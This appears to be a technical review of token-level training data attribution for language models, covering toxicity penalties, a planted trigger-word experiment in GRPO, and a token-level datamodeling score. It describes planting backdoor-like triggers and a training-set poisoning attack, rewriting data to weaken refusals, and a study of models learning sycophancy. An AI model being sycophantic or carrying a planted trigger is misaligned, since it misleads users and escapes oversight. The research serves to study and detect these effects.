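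Penalizing tokens is a poor test of how much influence they had, because the penalty adds a training signal that normal training never contained. Suppose an insult occurs 1,000 times in similar contexts and the selection finds 500 of them. Masking those 500 may change little, because the model can learn the word from the rest. Penalizing them instead cancels the gradient from the other 500 in a plain gradient step, so the penalty has a large effect even though masking has almost none.

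Coalson and colleagues took Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, pretrained on a different corpus, and fine-tuned them on the web text with the penalty. Expected maximum toxicity fell by a factor of at least three, even though the penalized tokens can have been at most a small part of the text that had made these models toxic. The result shows that penalizing the tokens helps suppress toxic language, but not that the tokens caused it.

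During training, a normal gradient shrinks as the model learns to predict the token, whereas the gradient of a penalty grows toward a limit as the token becomes less likely. The penalty term itself has no lower bound.

### How much of the effect comes from the scores

The component comparison has no random-token control. The closest substitute penalizes the tokens ranked highest by plain influence, without the harmless examples or the selection procedure. It cut expected maximum toxicity by only 22%, less than half the reduction from masking the better-selected tokens, even though a penalty is a stronger intervention than a mask. The plain influence ranking therefore did not identify the most useful tokens.

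The neighbors were essential too. When Coalson and colleagues left them out, expected maximum toxicity was 0.44, compared with 0.135 in the standard setup. The smaller number of tokens doesn't explain this, because selecting only 5 million tokens, neighbors included, gave 0.32. Toxicity rose to 0.48 with two neighbors on each side, which they attribute to including too much harmless text. If the scores ranked individual tokens accurately, adding neighbors with lower scores should not have helped this much. Toxic phrases usually span several tokens, so penalizing one token may do little if the rest of the phrase still teaches the model to write it.

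Coalson and colleagues also used one model's scores to train another. The tokens that two models selected overlapped by 45% on average, far above the 2% expected by chance. Although more than half of the tokens differed, swapping one model's selection for another's changed expected maximum toxicity by at most 0.044. Many selections of toxic text evidently work about equally well, so one selection's success is weak evidence that its individual token scores were right.

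They ran each setup only once, because repeats would have meant pretraining dozens of models. The main result is unlikely to be due to chance, since the penalty reduced expected maximum toxicity at least fourfold on all four models trained from scratch. The comparisons between setups on the 410-million-parameter model are less certain.

### A few important tokens in a long document

IF-Guide's first attempt failed partly because it gave each document a single score. Suppose five tokens in a 500-token document have a true score of 1, the rest have a true score of 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimates for the five important tokens sum to 5 on average, with an error of about 0.7. The sum over the whole document is also 5 on average, but its error is about 6.7, so the important tokens are almost impossible to detect from the total even though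 they are easy to find individually.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found this dilution in practice. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as functions that always return the same value, so they knew which documents taught each fact. In one test, 50 documents taught each of 50 facts, alongside an equal number of distractors that resembled the test questions. They ranked the documents by a simple gradient dot product. When they averaged the scores over all tokens, 1% of a fact's 50 documents appeared in the top 50. When they averaged over only the ten highest-scoring tokens, 30% did.

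Changing the loss used for scoring helped as well. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the token. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length:

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

A model that has learned a fact predicts it confidently, so the factor $1-p$ gives almost no weight to the tokens that state the fact. The new loss found 35% of the documents on its own and all of them when combined with the ten-token average.

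They then tested the new loss on an existing fact-tracing benchmark by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining with eight random seeds. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, an attribution method based on compressed gradients. For EK-FAC, the new loss and the ten-token average together increased it from 30% to 46%. Averaging over ten tokens instead of all of them changed the drop by only six points at most here, so the best number of tokens seems to depend on how widely a document's evidence is spread.

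These retraining runs support the document rankings, but they don't test the scores of single tokens, and those scores don't predict the effect of masking a token. Yu and colleagues score a token by tracing the whole document's loss through the model's computations at that token's position, so the score includes the token's role as context for later tokens. IF-Guide instead traces the loss of one token back through the computations at all earlier positions. Both kinds of score sum to the document's score, but only IF-Guide's isolates the loss of one token, which is what a mask removes.

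The negative log-odds may also be wrong for reinforcement learning, because the factor $1-p$ is part of the actual training step. Dropping it makes sense when a finished model scores text it was trained on, because $p$ was lower when the model learned that text. A rollout token's score uses the model at the time of the update, so $p$ already has the right value, and dropping the factor would exaggerate the influence of tokens with high probability. But this difference in timing can't fully explain the improvement, since the two changes also helped TracIn, which uses checkpoints saved during training.

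### When influential examples do no better than random ones

In fine-tuning, examples chosen by influence often perform no better than random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learn to decline unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to select the 2.5% of training examples predicted to strengthen this behavior most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They then deleted these examples, counted them twice, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. Every run used the same data order, and random examples served as controls.

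Deletion and double counting had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the answers moved the behavior strongly in the intended direction, more than rewriting random examples did. The largest model showed a similar contrast when the target was refusing harmful requests. The table shows its scores on HarmBench, a safety benchmark where higher scores are safer. The unmodified run scored 0.841.

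| Change to the examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting examples from either end of the ranking gave the same score. Counting them twice moved the score opposite to the prediction in both cases, although differences this small could be chance. Only rewriting the examples to discourage refusal had a large effect, and the effect was largest for those predicted to strengthen refusal.

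Luo and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each intervention changes. An influence score predicts the effect of slightly changing the weight of the existing answer. Rewriting replaces that answer's gradient with a new one, so the score doesn't predict the effect of rewriting. Many of the selected examples, from both ends of the ranking, concerned unanswerable questions. Ranking by influence had thus identified examples where a different answer would matter, even though changing the weight of the original answer mattered little. A token mask changes only the weight, so the failure of deletion is more relevant to testing scores than the success of rewriting.

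Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found the same problem with other behaviors. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% that various attribution methods ranked highest, and retrained. For most behaviors, though not for refusal, this was no better than removing random examples. For example, the model learned to tell users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained such a phrase, but removing the top 10% did not reduce the behavior.

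They suspect that the model learned most of these behaviors before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant persona that almost any chat data can bring out. When they trained on coding problems alone, most of the behaviors still appeared, but refusal did not increase. Reinforcement learning also starts from a model that can already produce most of the behaviors it strengthens, so these results may apply to it better than IF-Guide's pretraining runs do.

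A tie with random removal doesn't necessarily mean the scores are wrong. If influence is spread almost evenly over the data, the top tenth of examples might account for 12% of the total. Accurate scores would then predict that removing it has barely more effect than removing a random tenth. A fair test has to compare the measured difference with the one the scores predict, and neither group reports that comparison.

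Such failures may also occur because gradients reflect the form of an answer more than its subject. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false and multiple choice. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had a cosine similarity near 0.4 after a correction for noise. Gradients from the same questions in different kinds of format had a similarity near zero. An influence score for refusals may therefore favor any text written like a refusal. IF-Guide's subtraction partly remedies this by canceling the form that the toxic and harmless examples share. For rollout tokens, a researcher could use the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant answer with similar length and formatting.

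### Masking compared with removing the text

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares masks and placeholders in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, pretrained without medical knowledge. A classifier, not an influence score, identified the medical tokens. Removal here means replacing those tokens with the placeholder.

Filtering tokens was more precise than filtering whole documents, doing less damage to the neighboring subject of biology for the same loss of medical ability. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute would. With document filtering, the factor was about 30.

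Removal was also harder to undo than masking. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, the one trained with removal needed about four times as many tokens as the masked one to catch up with an unfiltered model. When they trained the models to refuse medical questions, the one trained with removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the masked one refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

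A likely reason for both differences is that the masked model still read the medical tokens as context. The placeholder may also have contributed, because it marked where the medical text had been.

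## Planted behaviors with a known cause

Retraining measures the effect of a set of tokens, but random seeds and hardware add noise to the measurement. Yu and colleagues therefore warn that a method may agree better with retraining without being better at finding the responsible data. Researchers can instead plant a known cause by adding training data that teach the model something it would otherwise never do, then check whether the method gives those data the highest scores.

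*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) plants a behavior with a known cause in an image classifier. The classifier was trained to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled as airplanes. It always classified zeros as airplanes, while a model trained without the zeros classified them almost at random. The zeros in the training set had clearly caused the behavior, but no standard influence estimator consistently ranked them at the top. The model learned them so easily that their gradients, and therefore their scores, soon became tiny. Dividing each gradient by its length largely fixed the ranking. TracIn with this change is called GAS, and it scores a training example by the cosine between its gradient and the target's, summed over checkpoints.

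### The BehaviorTrace experiment

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behavior in GRPO training. The experiment, BehaviorTrace, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples, so training began with a supervised warm-up of 200 steps on ten examples of the pairing. GRPO then ran for 1,000 steps, each with four prompts and four rollouts per prompt.

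During the first 200 of these steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus reward of 8, which they received if they contained QZXBT. These boosted rollouts are the known cause. Nautiyal's base rates imply that roughly 1,500 of the 3,200 early rollouts were boosted, so about nine in ten eligible rollouts already contained the word. Nautiyal confined the bonus to an early window because a test of attribution needs a cause that a method could find.

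Nautiyal measured the behavior on 20 held-out prompts that contained "frobnitz" but did not ask for QZXBT. Models trained with three different seeds wrote QZXBT in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of these prompts.

An earlier, closely matched setup, in which the bonus applied throughout training, provides evidence that the boosted rollouts cause the behavior. Retraining without them lowered the behavior rate by 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300 on the three seeds, while removing equally many random rollouts that had not received the bonus did not change the rate on any seed. With 20 prompts, the drops are seven, three and six prompts, so the effect on the second seed alone could be chance, but all three together are hard to explain by chance. The bonus was not the only cause, since the rate on the first seed was still about 0.65 without the boosted rollouts, which Nautiyal attributes to the warm-up.

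The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because unboosted rollouts could contain QZXBT too. Suppose three rollouts in a group of four contain the word, two of them receive the bonus, and the rewards are otherwise equal. The boosted rollouts have an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. If the word's gradient is the same each time, its three occurrences add up to a push of +1 toward writing it. If the boosted rollouts are removed and the original advantages are kept, the remaining occurrence gives a push of −1, so the update makes the word less likely. If the advantages are recomputed, the two remaining rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing. Nautiyal does not say whether the retraining recomputed them. If it kept the original advantages, part of the drop would come from penalties that the boosted rollouts had offset.

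### Gradient size and missing headroom

Nautiyal first tested attribution with one gradient per training step, so all 16 rollouts in a step received the same score. The test measured what share of the run's N highest-scoring rollouts had received the bonus, where N was the total number of rollouts that received it.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best targeted method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
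| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Best possible with one score per step | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

The targeted methods, which compare each gradient with the gradient of writing QZXBT, did more than four times as well as chance. But ranking by gradient size, which uses no target, did better than they did on two of the three seeds.

This is because a group's contribution to the update depends on how mixed its rewards are. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the contribution equals the factor $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$ from earlier times the difference between the average gradients of the rewarded and unrewarded rollouts. Here $\alpha$ is the share of rewarded rollouts. In a group of four, the factor is 0.43 when one or three rollouts earn the reward and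 0.5 when two do, so all groups with mixed rewards contribute on a similar scale. The size of the bonus hardly matters because GRPO divides it out. If the rewards are otherwise equal, a bonus of 8 gives the same advantages as a bonus of 1.

A step's gradient thus tends to be large when many of its groups have mixed rewards. The random bonus created such groups throughout the first 200 steps, so gradient size identifies the early steps without any information about QZXBT. GAS does not solve this problem, as it gave the same results as ordinary inner products to three decimals. Normalization also cannot help when a step has no gradient, because the score is zero with or without it.

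Gradient size belongs in an influence score because a larger gradient changes the model more. But if a score based on size alone can pass a test, passing is no evidence that comparing the gradient with the target adds anything.

The test also left little room for a good method to beat a poor one. About half of the rollouts in each early step were boosted, with somewhat more in some steps by chance. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would reach only 0.55 to 0.58, while choosing early steps at random gives 0.43 to 0.47. Among the early steps alone, every method, including random ranking, stayed within about 0.03 of chance. No method can separate a boosted rollout from its unboosted sibling if both have the same score, and a token-level test would fail in the same way if every token had its rollout's score.

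### Fluency and unstable verdicts

Separating rollouts within a step requires a gradient for each rollout, but the training logs stored only hashes of the responses, so Nautiyal sampled new groups from each seed's model at step 100. Nautiyal then tested whether each method scored a response containing QZXBT above one without it from the same group. The area under the curve (AUC) is the share of such pairs that a method orders correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. The model had not trained on any of these responses, so the test shows whether scores track the behavior, not whether they identify its cause.

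A simple baseline performed at least as well as every gradient method computed on the same samples. It ranked responses by fluency, the average log-probability the model gave to their tokens. On the third seed, the AUC was 0.724 for fluency, 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for GAS. On the other two seeds, the AUC for fluency was between 0.78 and 0.80.

Fluency works because the behavior was nearly universal by step 100, when 82 to 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so the model was unlikely to write a response without it. For example, if the model gives QZXBT a probability of 0.9, any other token in that position has a log-probability of at most −2.3, compared with −0.1 for QZXBT. In a 20-token response, this difference alone lowers the average log-probability by 0.11. Any score that tracks a response's probability will therefore appear to detect the behavior. Consistent with this explanation,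 fluency was least informative on the seed where the behavior was least common.

Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict linearly within a group. Nautiyal also used a stricter target, the gradient of a sentence containing QZXBT minus the gradient of the same sentence with a neutral word replacing QZXBT. The table shows the results for gradient direction (GAS, after subtracting each group's average gradient) and for gradient size, with 95% confidence intervals.

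| Seed | Final behavior rate | AUC, gradient direction | AUC, gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

Someone who ran only one seed could have concluded that only size matters, that only direction matters, or that both do, depending on the seed. Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction would have to clearly beat both chance and size, and it did not do so on any seed.

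Sampling new responses from the same model could also change the conclusion. In a second sample from seed 1's model, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not distinguishable from chance. This change in the conclusion depends partly on the threshold for significance. If the second estimate was as precise as the first, the two differ by less than two standard errors, so both are compatible with a weak signal. The gap in gradient size between seeds 0 and 1 is harder to attribute to the sampled responses because it is more than three standard errors, though it was smaller in second samples from the same two models (0.667 and 0.581).

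Response length may explain some of the results for gradient size, because Nautiyal divides each response's gradient by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this step as a source of bias in GRPO. If token gradients are nearly perpendicular, their average over 25 tokens is about twice as large as over 100. Gradient size would then separate responses containing QZXBT from the others on any seed where they happened to be shorter. The controls did not cover length, so this explanation remains a guess.

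### The trigger token and its target

The most consistent result came from single tokens. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the trigger token, QZXBT, in the model's responses with two versions of the target. The in-context target is the gradient of QZXBT where it occurs in responses, and the constructed target is its gradient when placed at the very start of a reply. On the three seeds, the cosines were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 with the in-context target, and −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 with the constructed target.

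The two targets involve predicting the same word in different contexts. Two gradients for the same token align strongly only if the model was in a similar state both times, and moving QZXBT from the middle of a sentence to the start of a reply changes that state. On seed 2, the constructed target would have given the trigger token a score with the wrong sign.

As with long documents, averaging over a response can hide a signal of this size. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, including the trigger, whose gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another. If all but the trigger's gradient are also perpendicular to the target, a cosine of 0.23 for the trigger becomes 0.023 for the whole response. This is a reason to score tokens separately, as Nautiyal recommends for future work.

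Nautiyal released BehaviorTrace with a checklist for other attribution methods. A method should beat rankings by gradient size and by fluency, and researchers should check the headroom before they set a threshold for success. They should build targets where the behavior occurs, repeat the test with several seeds and several samples from each model, and confirm that the stored gradients cover the relevant parameters. An earlier version of the code kept only the first 65,536 parameters, about 43 rows of the token embedding table, and QZXBT's row was not among them. The final version adds every parameter's gradient, with a random sign, into one of 65,536 sums, which approximately preserves inner products.

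### Why alignment is not yet evidence of cause

A cosine doesn't distinguish the planted cause from its opposite, because it omits the advantage, which determines whether training on a token raised or lowered the target. QZXBT in a boosted rollout and QZXBT in an unboosted sibling can have the same gradient and cosine, even though training on the boosted one made the word more likely and training on the other made it less likely.

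The gradients of any word that recurs in similar contexts would probably also align somewhat, whether or not training reinforced it. A useful control would compare the gradients of an unrewarded word across responses. If their cosines were also between 0.1 and 0.3, the result for QZXBT would show only that the same token recurs in similar contexts.

The measurements also come from one checkpoint, and an effect there may not last. A token can push the model toward QZXBT at step 100 but make little difference to it at step 1,000. In Liu and colleagues' moon-landing task, scores that covered a single round tended to overstate the long-term value of actions taken late in an episode.

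### The missing experiment

Nautiyal did not retrain with tokens masked, so the token-level result is only suggestive. The natural test would mask only the trigger tokens in the boosted rollouts and compare the result with masking the same number of other tokens in those rollouts. Every run would start from the same model after the warm-up, and the masks would leave the text, the advantages and the token total unchanged.

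The earlier group of four rollouts shows what to expect. Two boosted rollouts and one unboosted rollout contain QZXBT, and the fourth does not. The table includes only the direct push from the trigger tokens.

| Training | Push toward QZXBT |
|---|---|
| No mask | +1 |
| Trigger masked in boosted rollouts | −1 |
| Equally many other tokens masked in boosted rollouts | +1 |
| Trigger masked in every rollout | 0 |

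Masking the trigger in boosted rollouts has an effect of 2, exactly the sum of the two masked tokens' scores, so it is a fair test of the scores. But the trigger tokens together contributed only +1, because the one in the unboosted rollout contributed −1. Masking the trigger everywhere measures that total and is the better guide to how much of the behavior the model learned from writing the word.

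As in other masked runs, the control tokens should match the trigger in gradient size and position. If the trigger mask lowers the behavior much more than a matched mask does, the trigger tokens were a cause. If both lower it equally, the surrounding text matters as much, perhaps because it trains the model to write sentences in which QZXBT comes next. If neither mask lowers it, the warm-up and the remaining tokens are enough to produce the behavior.

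The rule "mask QZXBT wherever the bonus applies" works with both frozen and fresh rollouts. With fresh rollouts, the effect can grow with each training step, because a model that writes QZXBT less often receives fewer bonuses. A rate measured on 20 prompts can only change in increments of 0.05, so the log-probability of QZXBT in context would be a more sensitive measure. Each version would need several seeds, since even unmasked runs ended with rates between 0.40 and 1.00.

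### One planted word and a diffuse disposition

Even a clear success would come from an easy case, because a text search for QZXBT, combined with the advantage, finds nearly all the boosted rollouts without any gradients. BehaviorTrace also covers only one small model and one training algorithm.

The model's architecture may have helped too. It has tied embeddings, so it uses the same table of token vectors to read tokens and to predict them. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists tied embeddings for the models with up to 3 billion parameters, but not for the 7B model. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shared table receives gradients from both uses, and that those from prediction dominate early in pretraining. Training can therefore change the same row of the table whenever the model reads or writes QZXBT.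 Some of the measured alignment may come from that row rather than from whatever connects "frobnitz" to QZXBT in the rest of the network. Recomputing the cosines without the table would show how much. Masking a word doesn't isolate its row from training, because the model still reads the word and the losses on later tokens still send gradients to that row.

Many behaviors that researchers care about have no trigger word. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In OLMo-3-7B, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one response in each pair over the other. For much of the data, a large model had written the preferred responses and a small, far less sycophantic model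 had written the rejected ones. Training on only those pairs gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses gave 0.6%, so the cause is clear at the level of the dataset.

The sycophancy isn't visible in individual examples. Only 11 conversations out of about 260,000 examples included a factual correction by the user, and none of them showed the behavior. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 examples that a leading attribution method ranked highest, and sycophancy did not fall. In earlier work, removing 30,000 examples chosen by the same method had eliminated 63% of a different behavior. Training on a random 75,000 examples was enough to produce the full effect, so more than 70% of the data could be removed at random without reducing it.

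When the cause is this diffuse, masking a few tokens would change little even if every score were accurate, so a test would have to mask large sets. GRPO differs from DPO, and OLMo's sycophancy stayed about the same in the reinforcement learning stage after DPO. But both methods learn from contrasts between responses, so GRPO could also strengthen a trait that is only slightly more common among the rewarded rollouts. To plant such a cause, a researcher could give a small bonus for a trait spread across whole responses, such as a slightly more deferential tone. The cause would then be known but not confined to any single token.

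## A linear datamodeling score for tokens

Masking a planted trigger tests a set of tokens that the researcher chose in advance. When a behavior has no trigger word and its cause is spread over many rollouts, the researcher has no obvious set to choose. The researcher can instead mask tokens at random many times, retrain each time, and check whether the scores predict which masks leave the target high or low. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) does this for training examples and is the standard retraining test of attribution methods in supervised learning.

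### The score for training examples

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the LDS together with the attribution method that gives the paper its name. They draw $M$ random subsets of the training set, each containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, and train a new model on each subset. The prediction for a subset $S_j$ is the sum of its examples' scores,

$$G(S_j) = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i,$$

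where $\tau_i$ is the score of example $i$ for the target $f$. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the $M$ predictions and the $M$ measured values of $f$. Researchers usually average it over many targets.

A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists. Suppose four training examples a, b, c and d have scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, and the target is a log-probability. Five subsets of two examples each might give these results.

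| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured target | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.9 | 1 | −2.1 | 1 |
| a, c | 0.7 | 2 | −2.4 | 3 |
| b, c | 0.6 | 3 | −2.2 | 2 |
| a, d | 0.4 | 4 | −2.9 | 5 |
| c, d | 0.1 | 5 | −2.7 | 4 |

Four subsets are one rank away from their predicted place, so the squared rank differences sum to 4, and the rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5\,(5^2 - 1)} = 0.8.$$

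Multiplying every score by ten would leave the result at 0.8, because the LDS tests whether the scores predict the order of the outcomes, not their sizes.

In their main experiments, Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets of half the training set, trained five models on each to average out the effect of the seed, and used 2,000 test examples as targets. TRAK had an LDS of 0.27 on an image classifier and 0.42 on a language model that judged whether a sentence answered a question, compared with 0.06 and 0.08 for TracIn. *Bergson* (2026), a more recent library for attribution, used 400 retrainings of GPT-2 and 50 targets. Extra targets add little computation, because every retrained model can be measured on all of them.

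Removing many examples at once also makes the effects easier to detect. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) benchmarked several attribution methods on neural networks. None predicted the effect of removing a single example better than chance, but most did better than chance on the LDS.

### Building the token version

No published study appears to have computed an LDS for the tokens of a language model's reinforcement-learning rollouts. The closest work is the test by Liu and colleagues on simulated robots, which used single actions as its units. The token version here and the variance calculations that follow from it are assembled from published parts.

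The researcher starts with a normal training run, saving the initial model, the rollouts, their advantages and the order of the batches, and then computes a score $s_{i,t}$ for every token and every target. A mask assigns each token a number $z_{i,t}$, which is 1 if the token is kept and 0 if it is masked, and keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the tokens. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) likewise defines removing a training example as giving its loss a weight of zero.

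For each of $M$ random masks, the researcher retrains from the initial model and measures the targets. The predicted outcome is the sum of the kept tokens' scores,

$$G(z) = \sum_i \sum_t z_{i,t}\, s_{i,t}.$$

The token LDS is the rank correlation between $G(z)$ and the measured target over the $M$ masks, averaged over targets. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) defines the measured value as the expected outcome over training seeds and derives corrections for using few seeds and few subsets.

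Each token's score must cover only that token's own loss term. The scores in *dattri-LLM* (2026), like those of Yu and colleagues, include the token's role as context, so they would correctly predict the effect of a loss mask only when summed over the whole sequence.

The prediction also relies on three assumptions. One is that the effect of masking a set of tokens equals the sum of the effects of masking each token alone (additivity).

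Every run also uses a fixed denominator, the original token total $N$, so masking one token doesn't give the others more weight. Keeping the same fraction of every batch and using the same number of updates also helps. *GRASP* (2026), a method for pretraining data, holds the training recipe and compute constant because subsets could otherwise differ in how much optimization they received. The Horvitz–Thompson reweighting of Sang and colleagues is an acceptable alternative when every token has the same chance of being kept, since it then preserves the ranking of the effects.

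The third assumption is that all runs follow the same rule for rollouts. If the rollouts are frozen, a mask can cover tokens from the whole run. If each run samples fresh rollouts, a mask given as a list of positions can cover only rollouts sampled before the first masked update, and the scores have to predict how the effect of those tokens carries through later, unmasked rounds.

### Why random token masks change so little

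A test of this kind needs masks whose predicted outcomes differ. If the masks keep or drop each token independently, every $z_{i,t}$ has variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and the variances of independent terms add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{token}} = \alpha(1-\alpha) \sum_i \sum_t s_{i,t}^2.$$

If the masks instead keep or drop whole rollouts, all the tokens of a rollout share one random choice, and the variance depends on the rollout totals $S_i = \sum_t s_{i,t}$:

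$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{rollout}} = \alpha(1-\alpha) \sum_i S_i^2.$$

If 1,000 rollouts each have 500 tokens and every token has the same score $s$, the sum of squared token scores is $500{,}000\,s^2$. The sum of squared rollout totals is $1{,}000 \times (500s)^2 = 250{,}000{,}000\,s^2$, which is 500 times as large.

Suppose the 500,000 tokens together raised the target log-probability by 4. The standard deviation of the predicted outcome across masks is then 0.003 when a random half of the tokens is kept, and 0.06 when a random half of the rollouts is kept. There is no reason to expect retraining noise to shrink along with the predicted differences. If it is about the same in both designs, the ratio of noise variance to signal variance is 500 times higher with token masks. The predicted differences are so small because every random half of the tokens contains almost the same mixture, which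 also explains why training on a random 20% of tokens gave a model nearly as good as normal training did.

When all scores are equal, the predictions differ only because some masks keep more tokens than others. Park and colleagues use subsets of equal size, which would remove this variation. The factor of 500 doesn't depend on masks varying in size, because equal-sized masks give the same factor if half of the rollouts have token scores of $+s$ and the other half have $-s$.

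Real scores will vary within a rollout. If the token scores in each rollout of length $T$ have an average of size $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ around it, the ratio of the two variances is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{rollout}}}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{token}}} = \frac{T\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The ratio ranges from $T$, when all tokens in a rollout have the same score, down to zero, when the scores cancel exactly. Rollout masks can give more variance than token masks even when the average score is small compared with the spread. With $T = 500$ and an average one tenth of the standard deviation, they give about five times as much.

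### When scores cancel within a rollout

Whole-rollout masks do worse when positive and negative scores offset each other. In the earlier example, the token scores of +0.04, +0.02, −0.05 and 0 total 0.01, which squared is 0.0001. The squared token scores sum to 0.0045, so masking tokens independently gives 45 times as much variance as masking the whole rollout. If the total were exactly zero, masking the whole rollout could not reveal the influence of any of the three tokens with nonzero scores.

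Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) saw something similar with training text in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained small language models on web text mixed with four kinds of arithmetic data and scored blocks of 512 tokens. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were each more than twice as common as expected among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks. These extremes canceled, leaving both kinds with average scores close to zero, so a test that compared only the averages of the four kinds would have missed the pattern.

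Masking whole rollouts has a more basic limitation as a test of token scores. The LDS then depends only on each rollout's total score, so a method could divide that total among the tokens in any way without changing the LDS.

Independent token masks do not fully solve this problem. If effects add up and retraining has no noise, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between predicted and measured outcomes under independent masks is

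$$r = \frac{\sum_{i,t} s_{i,t}\, e_{i,t}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,t} s_{i,t}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,t} e_{i,t}^2}},$$

where $e_{i,t}$ is the true contribution of the token. This is the cosine between the list of scores and the list of true contributions. The rank correlation should be similar, since Vary and colleagues found that the two kinds of correlation differed by at most about 0.02 in supervised tests.

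Now suppose a method gets every rollout total right but gives all tokens in a rollout the same score, $S_i/T$. It has no information about which tokens mattered. Its correlation is nevertheless

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}},$$

or 0.71 when the average and the spread within a rollout are equally large. A token LDS of 0.7 could therefore come entirely from knowing which rollouts mattered. Any method that knows the advantages already has part of that knowledge.

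### Other ways to draw the masks

One remedy is to keep the same number of tokens in every rollout and choose them at random. Scores that are constant within a rollout then predict the same outcome for every mask, so getting the rollout totals right doesn't improve the datamodeling score. This design also keeps the denominator the same in every rollout, so it suits objectives that average within rollouts first. But it discards the variation between rollouts, which may have been most of the signal.

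Masking spans of consecutive tokens can recover some signal. If the 25 tokens in each span share the same score, the variance is 25 times as large as with single tokens. The researcher can also fix the number of spans kept in each rollout. The table compares the designs for 500-token rollouts in two cases, in units of the variance from independent token masks. In the first case, all tokens in a rollout have the same score. In the second, scores are positive in the first half of each rollout and equally large but negative in the second half.

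| Units kept at random | Same score throughout | Halves cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Whole rollouts | 500 | 0 |
| Spans of 25 tokens | 25 | 25 |
| Single tokens, same number in every rollout | 0 | 1 |
| Spans of 25 tokens, same number in every rollout | 0 | 26 |

Fixing the number of spans in every rollout looks like the best general choice, because it gives a stronger signal than single tokens and still tests differences within a rollout. However, it tests only each span's total score, so if positive and negative tokens alternate, their scores cancel within spans, as they can within a rollout. Ending spans where sentences or reasoning steps end would probably be better than using a fixed grid, which can split an influential phrase.

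Another option is to mask token types, for example every "wait" in one run and every "however" in another. If the occurrences of a word have similar scores, their effects accumulate as they do in a span. The rule also works with fresh rollouts. But the total effect of a word can be small, because it occurs in both successful and failed rollouts and its advantage changes sign between them. Token frequencies also differ greatly, so a few very common tokens, such as the comma and "the", may account for most of the variance, in which case the LDS would mainly test their scores.

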